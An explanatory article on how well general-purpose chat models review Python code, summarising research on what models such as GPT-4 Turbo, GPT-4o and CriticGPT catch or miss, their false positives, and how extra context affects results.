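# General-Purpose Chat Models as Python Code Reviewers: What They Catch, What They Miss and How Experienced Developers Respond

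## How code review works and what a chat model is given to review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it joins the code that a whole team shares. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks what a line is for and suggests improvements. Until a few years ago the reviewer was a person, but a developer can now give the same code to a general-purpose chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These are large language models trained for many tasks, with no special training for code review, and people use them by typing requests (prompts). Several companies also sell code review agents, which run on such a model, read a proposed change and post comments by themselves.

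*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, traces formal review to Michael Fagan's 1976 account of inspections at IBM, which had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Most teams today use a lighter process, which *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes as informal and asynchronous, with one or more developers each looking over a colleague's change in their own time before it is merged.

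### From pull request to merge

Many open-source Python projects keep their code on GitHub, where a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Others can read and comment on the proposal before anyone merges it into the shared code base. Reviewers mostly read the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes.

*Lifecycle of a pull request*, a page in the Python Developer's Guide, describes how changes are made to CPython, the standard implementation of Python. The author makes the change on a separate branch, runs the tests and commits the result. An automatic style check can block the commit before anyone else sees it. The author then opens a pull request, and reviewers comment. The author responds by pushing further commits or arguing the point, and this repeats until the reviewers accept or reject the change. A member of the core team merges accepted changes.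 Another page of the guide, *Accepting pull requests*, suggests that this member wait for approval from anyone else who was heavily involved in the review.

GitHub gives a reviewer three verdicts: "comment" (feedback without a decision), "approve" and "request changes". A project's administrators can require approvals before a merge. Reviewers can also comment on single lines. Each of these comments starts a discussion thread, which someone can later mark as resolved even if the problem has not been fixed. Since August 2026, GitHub has let people who resolve a comment from its own agent, Copilot code review, pick a reason, and two of the three choices are "Won't fix" and "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026).

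Under the Python Developer's Guide, CPython reviewers should build the program, reproduce the original bug, apply the change, check whether the bug is gone and then try corner cases the author may have missed. Anyone who recommends a merge should first run the whole test suite. A chat model that receives only text can do none of this. People might still want a model's help because reviews are scarce. According to the guide, the lack of reviews is a bottleneck, reviewing is nobody's job, and a contributor who hears nothing should wait a month before sending a reminder.

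Code review is meant to do more than find bugs. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* lists knowledge transfer, shared ownership, design feedback and informal mentoring among the benefits that practitioners and researchers report. If two people have read a piece of code, the team does not depend on one of them staying. Review also spreads responsibility. In the interviews behind *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability among peers as something like a social contract that both the team and the individual upheld. When a language model reviewed their code, they felt answerable only to their own professional standards.

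Some Python projects hold people responsible for the reviews and code they produce with AI tools. BeeWare, a set of tools for writing apps in Python, adopted a policy in April 2026 that requires anyone who reviews with an AI tool to understand the code and be able to justify each comment. BeeWare's *AI Policy* rules out "The AI said this was a problem" as an answer. CPython has a similar rule for contributions. Under the Python Developer's Guide's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, the person who submits a pull request is responsible for its content, whatever tool produced it.

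*The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, partly on the grounds that human reviewers were never very good at finding deep faults. It cites a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind and are valuable mainly for knowledge transfer and maintainability. That evidence could just as well support keeping people involved, since a model's comments do not help a colleague learn the code. The 100 developers in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), who worked at five companies, expected review to stay essential over the next five years, and almost all expected language models to take an active part in it.

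### Functional defects and evolvability issues

Reviewers find two classes of defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, define a functional defect as one that may cause the system to fail when the code runs. A wrong condition in an "if" statement is an example. An evolvability defect, called an evolvability issue from here on, does not affect the code's behaviour but makes the code harder to understand, extend or modify, or less consistent with the project's standards. Examples include misleading names, duplicated logic and a function in the wrong module.

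To see how common each class is, Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software in C and C++. The two researchers also collected 23 student reviews of Java code. After they removed false positives (reported problems that weren't real), 77% of the issues from the company were evolvability issues and 23% were functional defects. In the student reviews, 85% were evolvability issues.

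This evidence comes from only one company and a class of students, but the ratio has held up elsewhere. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, Beller and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects and found a ratio of about 75 to 25.

These figures cover only what reviewers found, and nobody knows what they overlooked. The company's developers had also tried out their code before each meeting, which would have removed the most obvious functional defects. None of the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied was in Python. Still, the ratio matters for judging a chat model, because a test that counts only bugs leaves out about three quarters of the issues human reviewers find. Evolvability issues also slow down later work. In two experiments that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, changes and fixes took 28% to 36% longer in the less evolvable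 of two programs that did the same thing.

### What Python's checkers leave for a reviewer

Python does not check types before a program runs. In Java or C++, a compiler rejects most attempts to pass text to a function that expects a number. Python runs the program, and the mistake appears only when the program reaches an operation that cannot handle the value, perhaps on a customer's machine. Developers can annotate a function with the types it expects, but the interpreter does not enforce the annotations.

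Static checkers, which are rule-based tools that look for faults without running the code, fill part of this gap. Type checkers such as mypy and Pyright compare type annotations with how the code uses each value, and they work best on thoroughly annotated code. Linters such as Ruff and Pylint flag unused imports, undefined names and departures from the style guide. They take very little computing time and always produce the same warnings for the same code and settings. Many projects run them on every commit, as CPython's developers do with their style check.

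So a review, by a person or a model, is useful only for what it adds to the checkers. A correct comment about an unused import is nearly worthless if the linter would have blocked the commit anyway. The same is true of comments on some of the issues in the 77%. About a tenth of the evolvability issues in Mäntylä and Lassenius's data concerned visual layout, and an automatic formatter could have fixed nearly all of those, the exception being missing blank lines between groups of statements.

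Vendors seem to agree that a model does not make the checkers redundant. GitHub (2025) announced that it was combining Copilot code review with CodeQL, a rule-based analysis engine, and ESLint, a linter for JavaScript. Its current documentation describes CodeQL's checks as a complement to the model's review.

### What the model sees

The simplest way to get a review from a chat model is to paste in the code and ask. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did this with GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT. Their prompt asked for "a detailed code review" of a program, followed by the code. This suits small, standalone programs like theirs. The Python ones were 75 to 426 lines long. In a larger project, a pasted file leaves out the code that calls it, the modules it imports and the tests. It also does not show which lines are new, so the model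 may comment on old code that the author never meant to change.

Adding the diff solves that last problem. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, gave GPT-4 Turbo one file as it stood before the change, together with the diff, and told it to list any issue or answer "none". The model got one file at a time, even where the pull request had changed several, and it did not get the title or description in which the author explains the purpose. Some of the human reviewers' comments were out of reach on those terms. One reviewer, for example, had called a check for a missing value unnecessary because code elsewhere in the project already made it. (More context is no sure remedy, though: the model matched fewer of the human comments when the researchers supplied the other files as well.)

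An intermediate option is to give the model the change and a selection of other code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AACR-Bench*, a set of review tasks in ten programming languages. They used search methods that pick the three pieces of code most similar to the change and add them to the prompt. These methods can miss the code that the change breaks, because that code may not resemble the change.

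An agent can look up context itself. Zhang and colleagues also ran models inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model decide which files to open and how many. Copilot code review has worked similarly for all paying users since March 2026. It fetches related code, the directory structure and references as needed, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). GitHub's documentation adds that the tool can read instructions the team has stored in the repository and draw on outside systems such as issue trackers.

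An agent with access to every file can still fail to open the relevant one, and Copilot falls back to a more limited review when the service that runs its searches is unavailable. Users also cannot choose the model behind Copilot, which GitHub describes as a tuned mix of models and prompts, so results for Copilot cannot be attributed to any single chat model. GitHub tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, and by default Copilot's reviews do not count towards a project's required approvals.

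Human reviewers work with different amounts of context too. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests, likens seeing only the diff to reading GitHub's notification email. Seeing the surrounding file as well is like using the website, and the fullest version is like having the whole project open in an editor.

### Four faults in one function

The example below is an invented illustration. A pull request adds this file to the code of an online shop:

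```python
# pricing.py
import json
from decimal import Decimal

from shipping import delivery_fee


def order_total(prices: list[Decimal], postcode: str) -> Decimal:
    """Return the order total in euros.

    Goods worth 100 euros or more get 10% off.
    """
    total = sum(prices, Decimal(0))
    if total > 100:
        total *= Decimal("0.9")
    return total + delivery_fee(postcode)
```

The shop's code already contains another file, which the pull request leaves alone:

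```python
# shipping.py
from decimal import Decimal


def delivery_fee(postcode: str) -> Decimal:
    """Return the delivery fee in cents."""
    return Decimal(1290) if postcode.startswith("9") else Decimal(490)
```

The file imports `json` but never uses it. A linter reports this immediately, and finding an unused import requires no knowledge of shops or discounts.

The comparison `total > 100` is a logic error. According to the description at the top of the function, goods worth exactly 100 euros should get the discount, but here they do not. A reviewer needs only the function to find this error, by comparing the code with its description. No ordinary linter or type checker will flag the line, because it is valid Python. However, the reviewer can see only that the code and the description disagree, and it may be the description that needs correcting.

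The delivery fee is in cents and the rest of the total is in euros, so an order of 50 euros with standard delivery comes to 540 euros instead of 54.90. The mismatch isn't visible in `pricing.py`, and the type checker doesn't report it because both amounts are `Decimal`. To find the error, a reviewer has to know or open `shipping.py`, or run the function and notice the absurd total. A model that has only the pasted file, with or without the diff, could at best flag the fee's unit as unclear. An agent could find the unit if it opened `shipping.py` or ran the function.

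Now suppose the team had agreed that goods already on sale should not count towards the discount. The function receives only a list of prices, with nothing to mark sale goods, so it miscalculates orders that include them. If the team had agreed to count sale goods, the same code would be right. The code doesn't show which rule the team chose, so a reviewer who wasn't at the meeting must find the decision in the pull request's description or an issue tracker, or ask. Teams can help by writing such decisions down. GitHub suggests using a file called AGENTS.md to tell Copilot, among other things, which patterns in the code are intentional. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) recommends the same kind of file because comments on design, maintainability and documentation often depend on knowledge specific to one repository.

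In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, engineers sorted 1,505 review comments by the context each one required. The changed lines were enough for 754 of them (50%), while 518 (34%) required the rest of the file and 233 (15%) required other files or the pull request's description. Models helped produce 1,114 of these comments, so the shares partly reflect the issues models tend to raise.

Kumar's benchmark relies on comments by human reviewers, and 69% of its pull requests are in Python. It classifies 66% of the pull requests as having an issue visible in the changed lines, 21% as needing the surrounding file and 12% as involving other files. But Kumar sorted them largely by where the reviewers had attached their comments. A complaint about the delivery fee would naturally go on the last line of `order_total`, which is a changed line, so it could count as visible in the diff. The 12% is therefore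 probably too low.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Recall is the share of real issues that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that point to real issues. A false positive is a comment that reports a problem the code does not have. Suppose a model reviews `pricing.py` and posts three comments: one on the unused import, one on the comparison, and a warning that adding the prices will introduce floating-point rounding errors. The warning is a false positive, because the `Decimal` type exists to avoid those errors. The model found two of the four faults, so its recall is 50%, and two of its three comments are right, so its precision is 67%.

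Improving one of these measures usually worsens the other, because a reviewer who comments more readily misses fewer problems but raises more false positives. Human reviewers raise false positives too. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions in which false positives made up 22% of the findings.

Both measures also require a list of the real issues, and no complete list exists for code from a live project. Researchers often use the human reviewers' comments instead, but then a model loses precision whenever it raises a real problem that the humans missed or chose not to mention. For example, Zhang and colleagues started with 391 issues from the original human reviews of 200 pull requests, and the list grew to 1,505 after engineers checked the models' suggestions.

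## Human and model reviews of the same pull requests

Crupi and colleagues checked whether the model found the issues that human reviewers had commented on, then judged by hand whether its other comments were any good. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2024. Their paper appeared in 2026, so its scores are for a model that was already old.

### How the researchers paired the comments

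The pull requests came from Python and Java projects on GitHub with at least ten contributors, 500 commits and 100 pull requests. The researchers started with the most-starred projects and dropped tutorials and projects with no commit in the past month. They took each remaining project's 100 latest pull requests and removed those that were opened by bots, had no comments or were not merged. They also ignored comments by bots and by the pull request's author. From the rest they drew 739 comments on 240 pull requests, and 382 of the comments concerned Python code.

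Two researchers independently labelled each comment with the improvement it asked for, such as renaming a variable. They could add new labels as they went, and at first their labels differed on 39% of the comments. They discarded 292 comments that were unclear or asked for no change (such as "thank you"), which left 447 valid comments on 179 pull requests.

GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed the files those comments were about, one at a time, each with its diff. The prompt told the model to act as an expert reviewer, report any issues or answer "none", be brief and not describe the change.

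One researcher compared each human comment with the model's review, and another checked the verdict. A comment counted as matched if the model recommended the same improvement in the same place. It counted as partially matched if the model identified the same type of issue in the same place but proposed a different solution or stayed vague. For example, a human might ask the code to raise an exception while the model only advised better error handling. Anything else was a miss. The researchers initially disagreed on 22% of the pairs, so these verdicts are partly a matter of judgment.

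### What the model missed

The model matched 45 of the 447 human comments (10%). Partial matches bring the total to 103 (23%), but some of them are weak. In one pull request to Ray, a Python framework for running programs across many machines, the human reviewer suggested new wording for a code comment. The model wrote that the new code lacked "detailed comments explaining the rationale". This counted as a partial match, although Crupi and colleagues note that the model made such general remarks in almost every review.

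The human reviewers asked for refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, in more than half of their comments (266). The model matched 8% of these. It did about as badly on other broad kinds of comment, including bug fixes, although it matched at least a third of the requests to correct typos in documentation. It also caught a few places where the code needed a check for a missing value. But it missed every faulty "if" condition the reviewers had pointed out, and matched none of their seven requests to rename a method.

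One plausible reason is that a warning about missing values applies to almost any code. The model raised robustness problems in most pull requests, so some of its warnings were likely to match a human's. But to find a wrong condition, a reviewer has to work out what the author meant it to do. For example, the discount in `order_total` wrongly leaves out orders of exactly 100 euros.

Some human comments depended on code the model did not have, but others did not. In Apache Flink, a Java system for processing data streams, a change switched the type of a constant from `Time` to `Duration` but left "TIME" in the constant's name. The reviewer asked for "DURATION" instead, while the model recommended no change. In Jenkins, a Java program that automates building and testing software, a new condition ensured that a user ID was neither missing nor blank. A line below it still replaced a missing ID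 with an empty string, and the reviewer pointed out that this was now unnecessary. The model did not mention the problem, although both lines were in its prompt.

The researchers tested whether the request for "any issue" had been too broad. They took three kinds of human comment that the model had never matched, which concerned method names, error messages and "if" conditions, and wrote prompts that pointed the model to each kind of problem. For method names, the prompt asked whether the names of the changed functions were meaningful and appropriate, and told the model to answer "ok" if they were. The model answered "ok" every time for all three kinds, so a more specific request did not help, at least in the categories where it had done worst.

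### What the model added

The model wrote 1,290 comments on the 179 pull requests, about seven each. The human reviewers averaged two and a half valid comments per pull request. 1,189 of the model's comments did not match any human comment, even partially.

Crupi and colleagues sorted these unmatched comments by type and counted the pull requests in which each type appeared:

- bugs, robustness and error handling: 126 pull requests (70%)
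- documentation: 68 (38%)
- performance, memory and multithreading: 65 (36%)
- duplicated, deprecated or unneeded code: 61 (34%)

Formatting, style and naming came up in 32 pull requests, and security in nine. The order was much the same for the Python pull requests, except that redundant code came up more often than performance (33 against 28). The model's comments were most often about things that could go wrong, whereas the human reviewers had mostly asked for cleaner code.

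To find out whether the unmatched comments were worth reading, two researchers judged a random sample of 292. They started with a choice between "meaningful" and "not meaningful", but after 30 comments they added categories for generic comments, which weren't wrong but gave a developer nothing to act on. They left 23 comments unjudged because a verdict would have required deep knowledge of the project. The other 269 divide as follows:

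| Verdict | Python | Java | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 64 (46%) | 51 (39%) | 115 (43%) |
| Not meaningful | 33 (24%) | 35 (27%) | 68 (25%) |
| Generic | 41 (30%) | 45 (34%) | 86 (32%) |
| Total | 138 | 131 | 269 |

The difference between the languages is small enough to be due to chance. Of the generic comments, 34 were requests for the author to double-check something, 44 were questions about whether further changes were needed, and eight were only summaries of the change.

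If these shares hold for all the unmatched comments, a typical review of seven comments would include nearly three that make a meaningful point no human had made. Nearly four would be wrong, irrelevant or generic. On average, about one comment in every two reviews would match a human's.

However, the standard for "meaningful" was fairly low. The label covered comments that identified real bugs, but also a suggestion, in a Java project, to log an exception along with the warning it triggered. The researchers were outsiders, and the projects' own developers might have rejected some of the comments the researchers accepted.

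Crupi and colleagues expect a model to make reviews take longer, because someone has to check every comment. They think better code may be worth the extra time, and recommend the model as an additional reviewer alongside humans. Tufano and colleagues had already tested whether a model adds to review time, in a study with 29 professional developers.

### A swapped variable and a false alarm

The most striking of the meaningful comments concerned Certbot, a Python program that obtains and renews the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Certbot can run a user's own script after it has tried to renew certificates. According to Certbot's changelog, version 2.7.0, released in October 2023, added two variables for such scripts. One lists the domains whose renewal succeeded, and the other lists those whose renewal failed. The pull request that the model reviewed shortened either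 list if it exceeded 16,000 characters. In simplified form, with shorter names, the code was:

```python
if len(renewed) > 16_000:
    renewed = renewed[:16_000]
if len(failed) > 16_000:
    renewed = failed[:16_000]
```

The last line should change `failed`, but it changes `renewed`. If the list of failed domains is too long, it replaces the list of renewed ones. The user's script then receives failed domains labelled as renewed, and the list of failed domains is still too long.

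The human reviewers missed this. A type checker would not have caught it, because both variables hold text, so the assignment is valid. Ordinary tests could easily miss it too, since the faulty line runs only when the list of failures is extremely long. GPT-4 Turbo reported a "probable error" and pointed out that the code assigned the list of renewed domains twice. It also wrote that the code never used the list of failed domains, which isn't quite right, because the faulty line reads from it. The comment would still have led a developer to the faulty line.

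The false alarm came from the same Ray pull request as the vague remark about documentation. The old code logged a single "Autoscaling" message. The new code logs "Upscaling" if the new number is higher than the old one and "Downscaling" if it is lower. The model called the new messages superfluous and warned that they could produce duplicates. But the messages are in different branches of the same "if" statement, so at most one can appear at a time.

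The diff contained everything needed to get this right, just as the four lines above do for the Certbot fault. The model followed a variable through two conditions in one project but failed to follow a simpler pair of conditions in another, so a developer can't tell which comments to trust from the kind of reasoning they require. The Ray comment would take only seconds to dismiss, but other false comments take longer. In ThingsBoard, a Java platform for connected devices, the model flagged an annotation as redundant because another method supposedly already had it. It didn't, but a developer would have had to look up that method to find out.

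### More context, fewer comments

The model had reviewed one file at a time, so missing context could have explained its low score. Crupi and colleagues tested this with a prompt that also included the pull request's title and description, every changed file with its diff, and the files that the changed files import.

GPT-4 Turbo can take in up to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers excluded 24 of the 179 pull requests, 16 of them in Python, because the changed files alone exceeded this limit. For 119 of the remaining 155, all the imported files fitted as well. For the other 36, the researchers included as many imported files as they could, giving priority to those imported by the most heavily changed files.

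| Result | One file and its diff | Whole pull request and imports |
|---|---|---|
| Human comments matched | 10% | 4% |
| Matched or partially matched | 23% | 6% |
| Pull requests passed without comment | 4% | 56% |
| Unmatched comments | 1,189 | 384 |
| Meaningful, of those judged | 43% | 31% |
| Not meaningful, of those judged | 25% | 48% |
| Generic, of those judged | 32% | 21% |

Human reviewers had found something to improve in each of these pull requests, but with the fuller prompt the model passed more than half of them. The comments it made were also worse, and almost half of those judged were not meaningful.

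The comparison has two weaknesses. The right-hand column leaves out the 24 pull requests with the longest files. The model also reviewed each pull request as a whole instead of file by file, as before, so a single "none" could now cover several files. This change may explain some of the drop. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the model missed so much because it was shown too little.

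A later test had a similar outcome. Kumar gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, a diff with a short summary, and then added information about the surrounding code and the tests. All eight scored highest with the least context. The longest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the shortest, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, which combines recall, precision and other measures, fell most on issues that require the rest of the file, from 0.22 to 0.10, although the extra material should have helped there. Kumar attributes the decline to models having trouble telling changed lines from unchanged ones when both appear in one long text.

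In both tests the researchers chose what the model saw. An agent that opens files as it needs them might do better, but access to a whole project doesn't guarantee it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gave three agents the full repository, and the agents identified at most 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. However, those reviews covered instruction files for coding agents, which are written in plain language rather than Python.

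GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its scores don't represent what chat models can do today. Newer models find more of the issues that human reviewers flag, but none of the eight that Kumar tested found more than 31% of them. The two studies used different pull requests and matching rules, so the improvement over the earlier 10% is only approximate.

Newer tools may also make fewer useless comments. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), human judges examined 150 comments from 11 review tools and found that 91 (61%) identified real issues. The closest figure for GPT-4 Turbo is about 47%, which counts as meaningful all its matched and partially matched comments and 43% of the rest. But the judges in the two studies applied different definitions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* found that newer agents' reviews still often dealt with different aspects of the code than human reviews did.

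### Why human comments are an imperfect standard

The 10% measures how much the model agreed with a few particular people. Finding the Certbot bug did not raise this figure, because no human had mentioned the bug.

According to Certbot's changelog, the developers found another fault in the same feature in August 2025. The program was not setting the two variables when renewals failed, although they had claimed that it did. If this fault goes back to the original change, the reviewers missed two defects in one small feature.

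The humans probably left out a lot elsewhere too. If 43% of all the unmatched comments were meaningful, the model made about 500 meaningful points that the humans had not, compared with the humans' 447. By that count, the humans found slightly less than half of the known issues. This is a rough estimate, since several of the model's comments may concern the same problem. Reviewers may also have noticed some problems and decided they weren't worth raising, which the GitHub record would not show.

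Every pull request in the sample also had at least one valid human comment, so the results give little evidence of how the model would respond to a change that human reviewers accepted without criticism. A developer who uses a model to review every change would often give it changes like this.

It can be hard to establish that a human and a model agree, even when they find the same problem. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* describes a case from python-telegram-bot, a library for building chatbots. A new check on the layout of an on-screen keyboard looked inside the first row before confirming that it was a sequence. The human reviewer pointed out that the input `[1]` would cause an error. OpenAI's Codex found the same flaw and added that `[]` and `[[]]` could also trigger it. A standard measure of shared wording still gave the two comments a similarity of zero.

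The benchmark avoids this problem by turning each human comment into a test that the original code fails. A coding agent then revises the code using the model's review. If the revised code passes the test, as it did with Codex's comment, the model gets credit regardless of how it worded the comment.

This method can be too strict about which solution a reviewer proposes. In PostHog, a Python-based analytics product, a change added a field for a list of column names, with a 200-character limit. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a limit, because someone might enter three names of 60 characters and run out of space. Claude Code also criticised the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 characters to match a similar field, or documenting the restriction. The test required the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit. Under Crupi and colleagues' rules, its comment would probably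 have counted as a partial match.

The human comment also had a flaw. In the code as the paper gives it, the limit applies to each name separately, so three 60-character names would fit easily. Claude Code gave a better reason for a change, although the human's proposed fix was more thorough.

Zhang and colleagues' longer list of issues is one way to allow for gaps in the human reviews. Kumar instead classifies comments as "plausible" if they are factually correct but match no human comment. These do not count as fabrications, but a review made up mostly of them loses some points.

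Crupi and colleagues did not ask other people to review the 179 pull requests, so the model's 10% cannot be compared with a human score. Kumar acknowledges that the benchmark has no human baseline, but supposes, based on earlier literature, that a second reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the issues the first one found.

One team's records suggest that reviewers can be very inconsistent. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), a blog post by a former engineering manager, describes an attempt to reproduce the judgement of that team's reviewers with Claude. Claude models collected 4,176 comments and summaries written by twelve reviewers over about 20 months, extracted what each reviewer tended to flag, and turned the patterns into 57 checks. Agents then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests, each in the version its first reviewer had seen.

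More than half of the pull requests failed at least one check, and the agents found about 700 issues. Of these, 71% had not been raised by either the human reviewers or the team's review bots. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the pull requests they handled, with a median of about 20%. In 65 cases, a reviewer had objected to a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another.

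This is an anecdote about one team, whose programming language Cate does not specify. Claude both wrote the checks and decided which code failed them, and many of the checks were mechanical rules that a linter could enforce better than a person. The agents could see the original reviews, which may have influenced them. Still, a list of real issues based on these reviewers' comments would have depended heavily on who reviewed the code.

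The overlooked issues may not have mattered much, either. Cate had Claude trace 345 of them to see whether a later bug fix or reversal touched the same lines. One had in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same pull requests. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most and covered only bugs, so it would have missed code that was merely harder to maintain. But the result suggests that a longer list of issues isn't necessarily a better standard unless someone also judges how important each issue is.

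### Ranking comments instead of matching them

Another approach is to show people several reviews of the same code and ask which is best. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) did this in *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, using requests from Code Review Stack Exchange, a website where volunteers review code that people post. Users vote on the reviews, and the person who posted the code can mark one as the accepted answer.

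The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4 Turbo, write a review for each request. They asked it to be useful, use no more than 200 words and avoid numbered lists. To limit the reading, they kept only cases where the request, the model's review and each of the three top-voted human reviews were at most 1,000 characters long. This left 280 requests.

Four judges ranked the four reviews of each pull request from best to worst, with no ties. Some judges were studying computer science and others worked as developers, but all had written and reviewed software on the job. The reviews appeared in random order and without their authors' names.

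The judges ranked the model's reviews significantly higher than the human ones, and even higher than the accepted answers. The model's most common rank was first. Among the human reviews, the judges preferred the accepted answers and those with the most votes, so their taste was not unusual.

The two studies measured different things, so this result can't be compared directly with the 10% match. A judge can prefer a model's review even if it makes none of the points in the human reviews. The tasks also differed. Human reviewers of pull requests to a large Python project often have the advantage of knowing the project, but those on Code Review Stack Exchange did not, because people there post self-contained code and explain what it is for.

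The length limit probably helped the model as well. It excluded every case in which any of the top three human reviews ran over 1,000 characters, and a thorough review of a program often needs more than that. The judges only ranked the reviews, and nobody separately checked whether the advice was correct. Heumüller and Ortmeier do not break the results down by programming language, so there is no separate result for Python.

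Heumüller and Ortmeier's main concern is that writing style may have influenced the judges, even though they were told to ignore it. The model's grammar and wording were noticeably more polished than those of most human reviewers, so the judges could sometimes guess which review came from the model. They may also have preferred smoother writing without realising it. Heumüller and Ortmeier argue that such a preference would itself be a warning, because developers could then accept weak advice that is well written. For a follow-up, they propose polishing the human reviews with an AI tool too, and checking that judges can't tell them from the model's before having the reviews ranked again.

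## Tests on code whose defects are already known

GPT-4 Turbo's 10% match with human comments doesn't measure the share of real problems it found, because the human reviewers missed some too. Researchers can avoid this by testing models on known defects, which they either plant in working code or take from bugs that developers later found and fixed. A model that doesn't mention a known defect has missed a real problem, whether or not human reviewers noticed it.

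Precision is harder to measure because a comment about something other than the known defect may be wrong, or it may point to a second bug that nobody had found. To count false positives, researchers also need to see how often the model reports defects in code they have good reason to think is sound, usually because it passes thorough tests.

### A worked example with 100 changes

Suppose a model reviews 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty and 90 are sound. It objects to 8 of the faulty changes but also raises false alarms on 18 of the sound ones. (The numbers are invented.)

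| | Model objects | Model approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Sound changes | 18 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 8 ÷ 26 = 31%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 44%

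F1 combines the other two measures into one score, which lies closer to the lower of them.

The model flags only one sound change in five, yet 69% of the changes it flags are sound, because sound changes are nine times as common as faulty ones. If 50 of the 100 changes were faulty, the same model would catch 40 of them and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. Researchers often test models on about equal amounts of faulty and sound code. A model tested this way would have lower precision in a project where most changes are sound.

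The share of correct verdicts can also be misleading. This model judges 80 of the 100 changes correctly, but a reviewer who approved every change would judge 90 correctly.

### Bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, most of it in Python. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had a model review the code three times and were supposed to keep only bugs that the model missed at least once.

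Other contractors then looked for the bugs, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals. Contractors rated the reviews without knowing who had written each one.

Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and the raters preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. When the code contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had already spotted, the raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

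CriticGPT was specially trained, so it wasn't a general-purpose chat model, but ChatGPT beat the contractors with only a prompt. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the Python libraries involved. A project's own maintainers might have done better.

The models also invented more problems and raised more trivial ones. Reviews that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. One program was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so a file in `/safedir_old` would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this, but it also warned that opening the file in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities, which was an exaggeration at best.

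In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than people working without the model. Raters preferred the edited reviews to those of unaided people in 60% of comparisons.

CriticGPT-style reviews did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct when they had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. The main tests were also limited to short programs with no surrounding files.

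### Correct Python functions that models rejected

Every program in OpenAI's two main tests had a known bug, so the tests couldn't measure how often a model objects to correct code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) measured this for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using short Python functions written to solve the 164 exercises in HumanEval, a standard programming test.

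Early AI coding tools had written 492 of the functions, of which 234 passed all their tests and 258 failed at least one. The researchers also included HumanEval's own 164 solutions, all of which pass. They told the models to think about edge cases, label each function correct or incorrect, and rewrite it if it was incorrect.

When the prompt included a description of the exercise, GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the 492 functions correctly and Gemini 63.9%. Calling every function incorrect would have scored 52%. Both models did worse without the description because they had to guess what the function was for. They would have the same problem with `order_total`, because `total > 100` doesn't look wrong without the description.

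The models often wrongly rejected HumanEval's own solutions. Even with the description, GPT-4o rejected 58% of them and Gemini a third. HumanEval's tests don't cover every possible input, so a few of these rejections may have been correct.

GPT-4o's rewrites repaired 68% of the faulty functions and Gemini's repaired 54%. But even with the description, GPT-4o broke about 10% of the correct functions, which then failed their tests, and Gemini broke 12% to 14%. Without the description, the figure rose to as much as 25%. GPT-4o rejected far more of HumanEval's solutions than it broke, so most of its objections there led to unnecessary changes that did not break the function.

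### From planted bugs to real pull requests

A model that does well on planted bugs can still do badly on real ones. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. (A different Kumar created *SWE-PRBench*.) The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.85 on the planted bugs but only 0.07 on the real pull requests.

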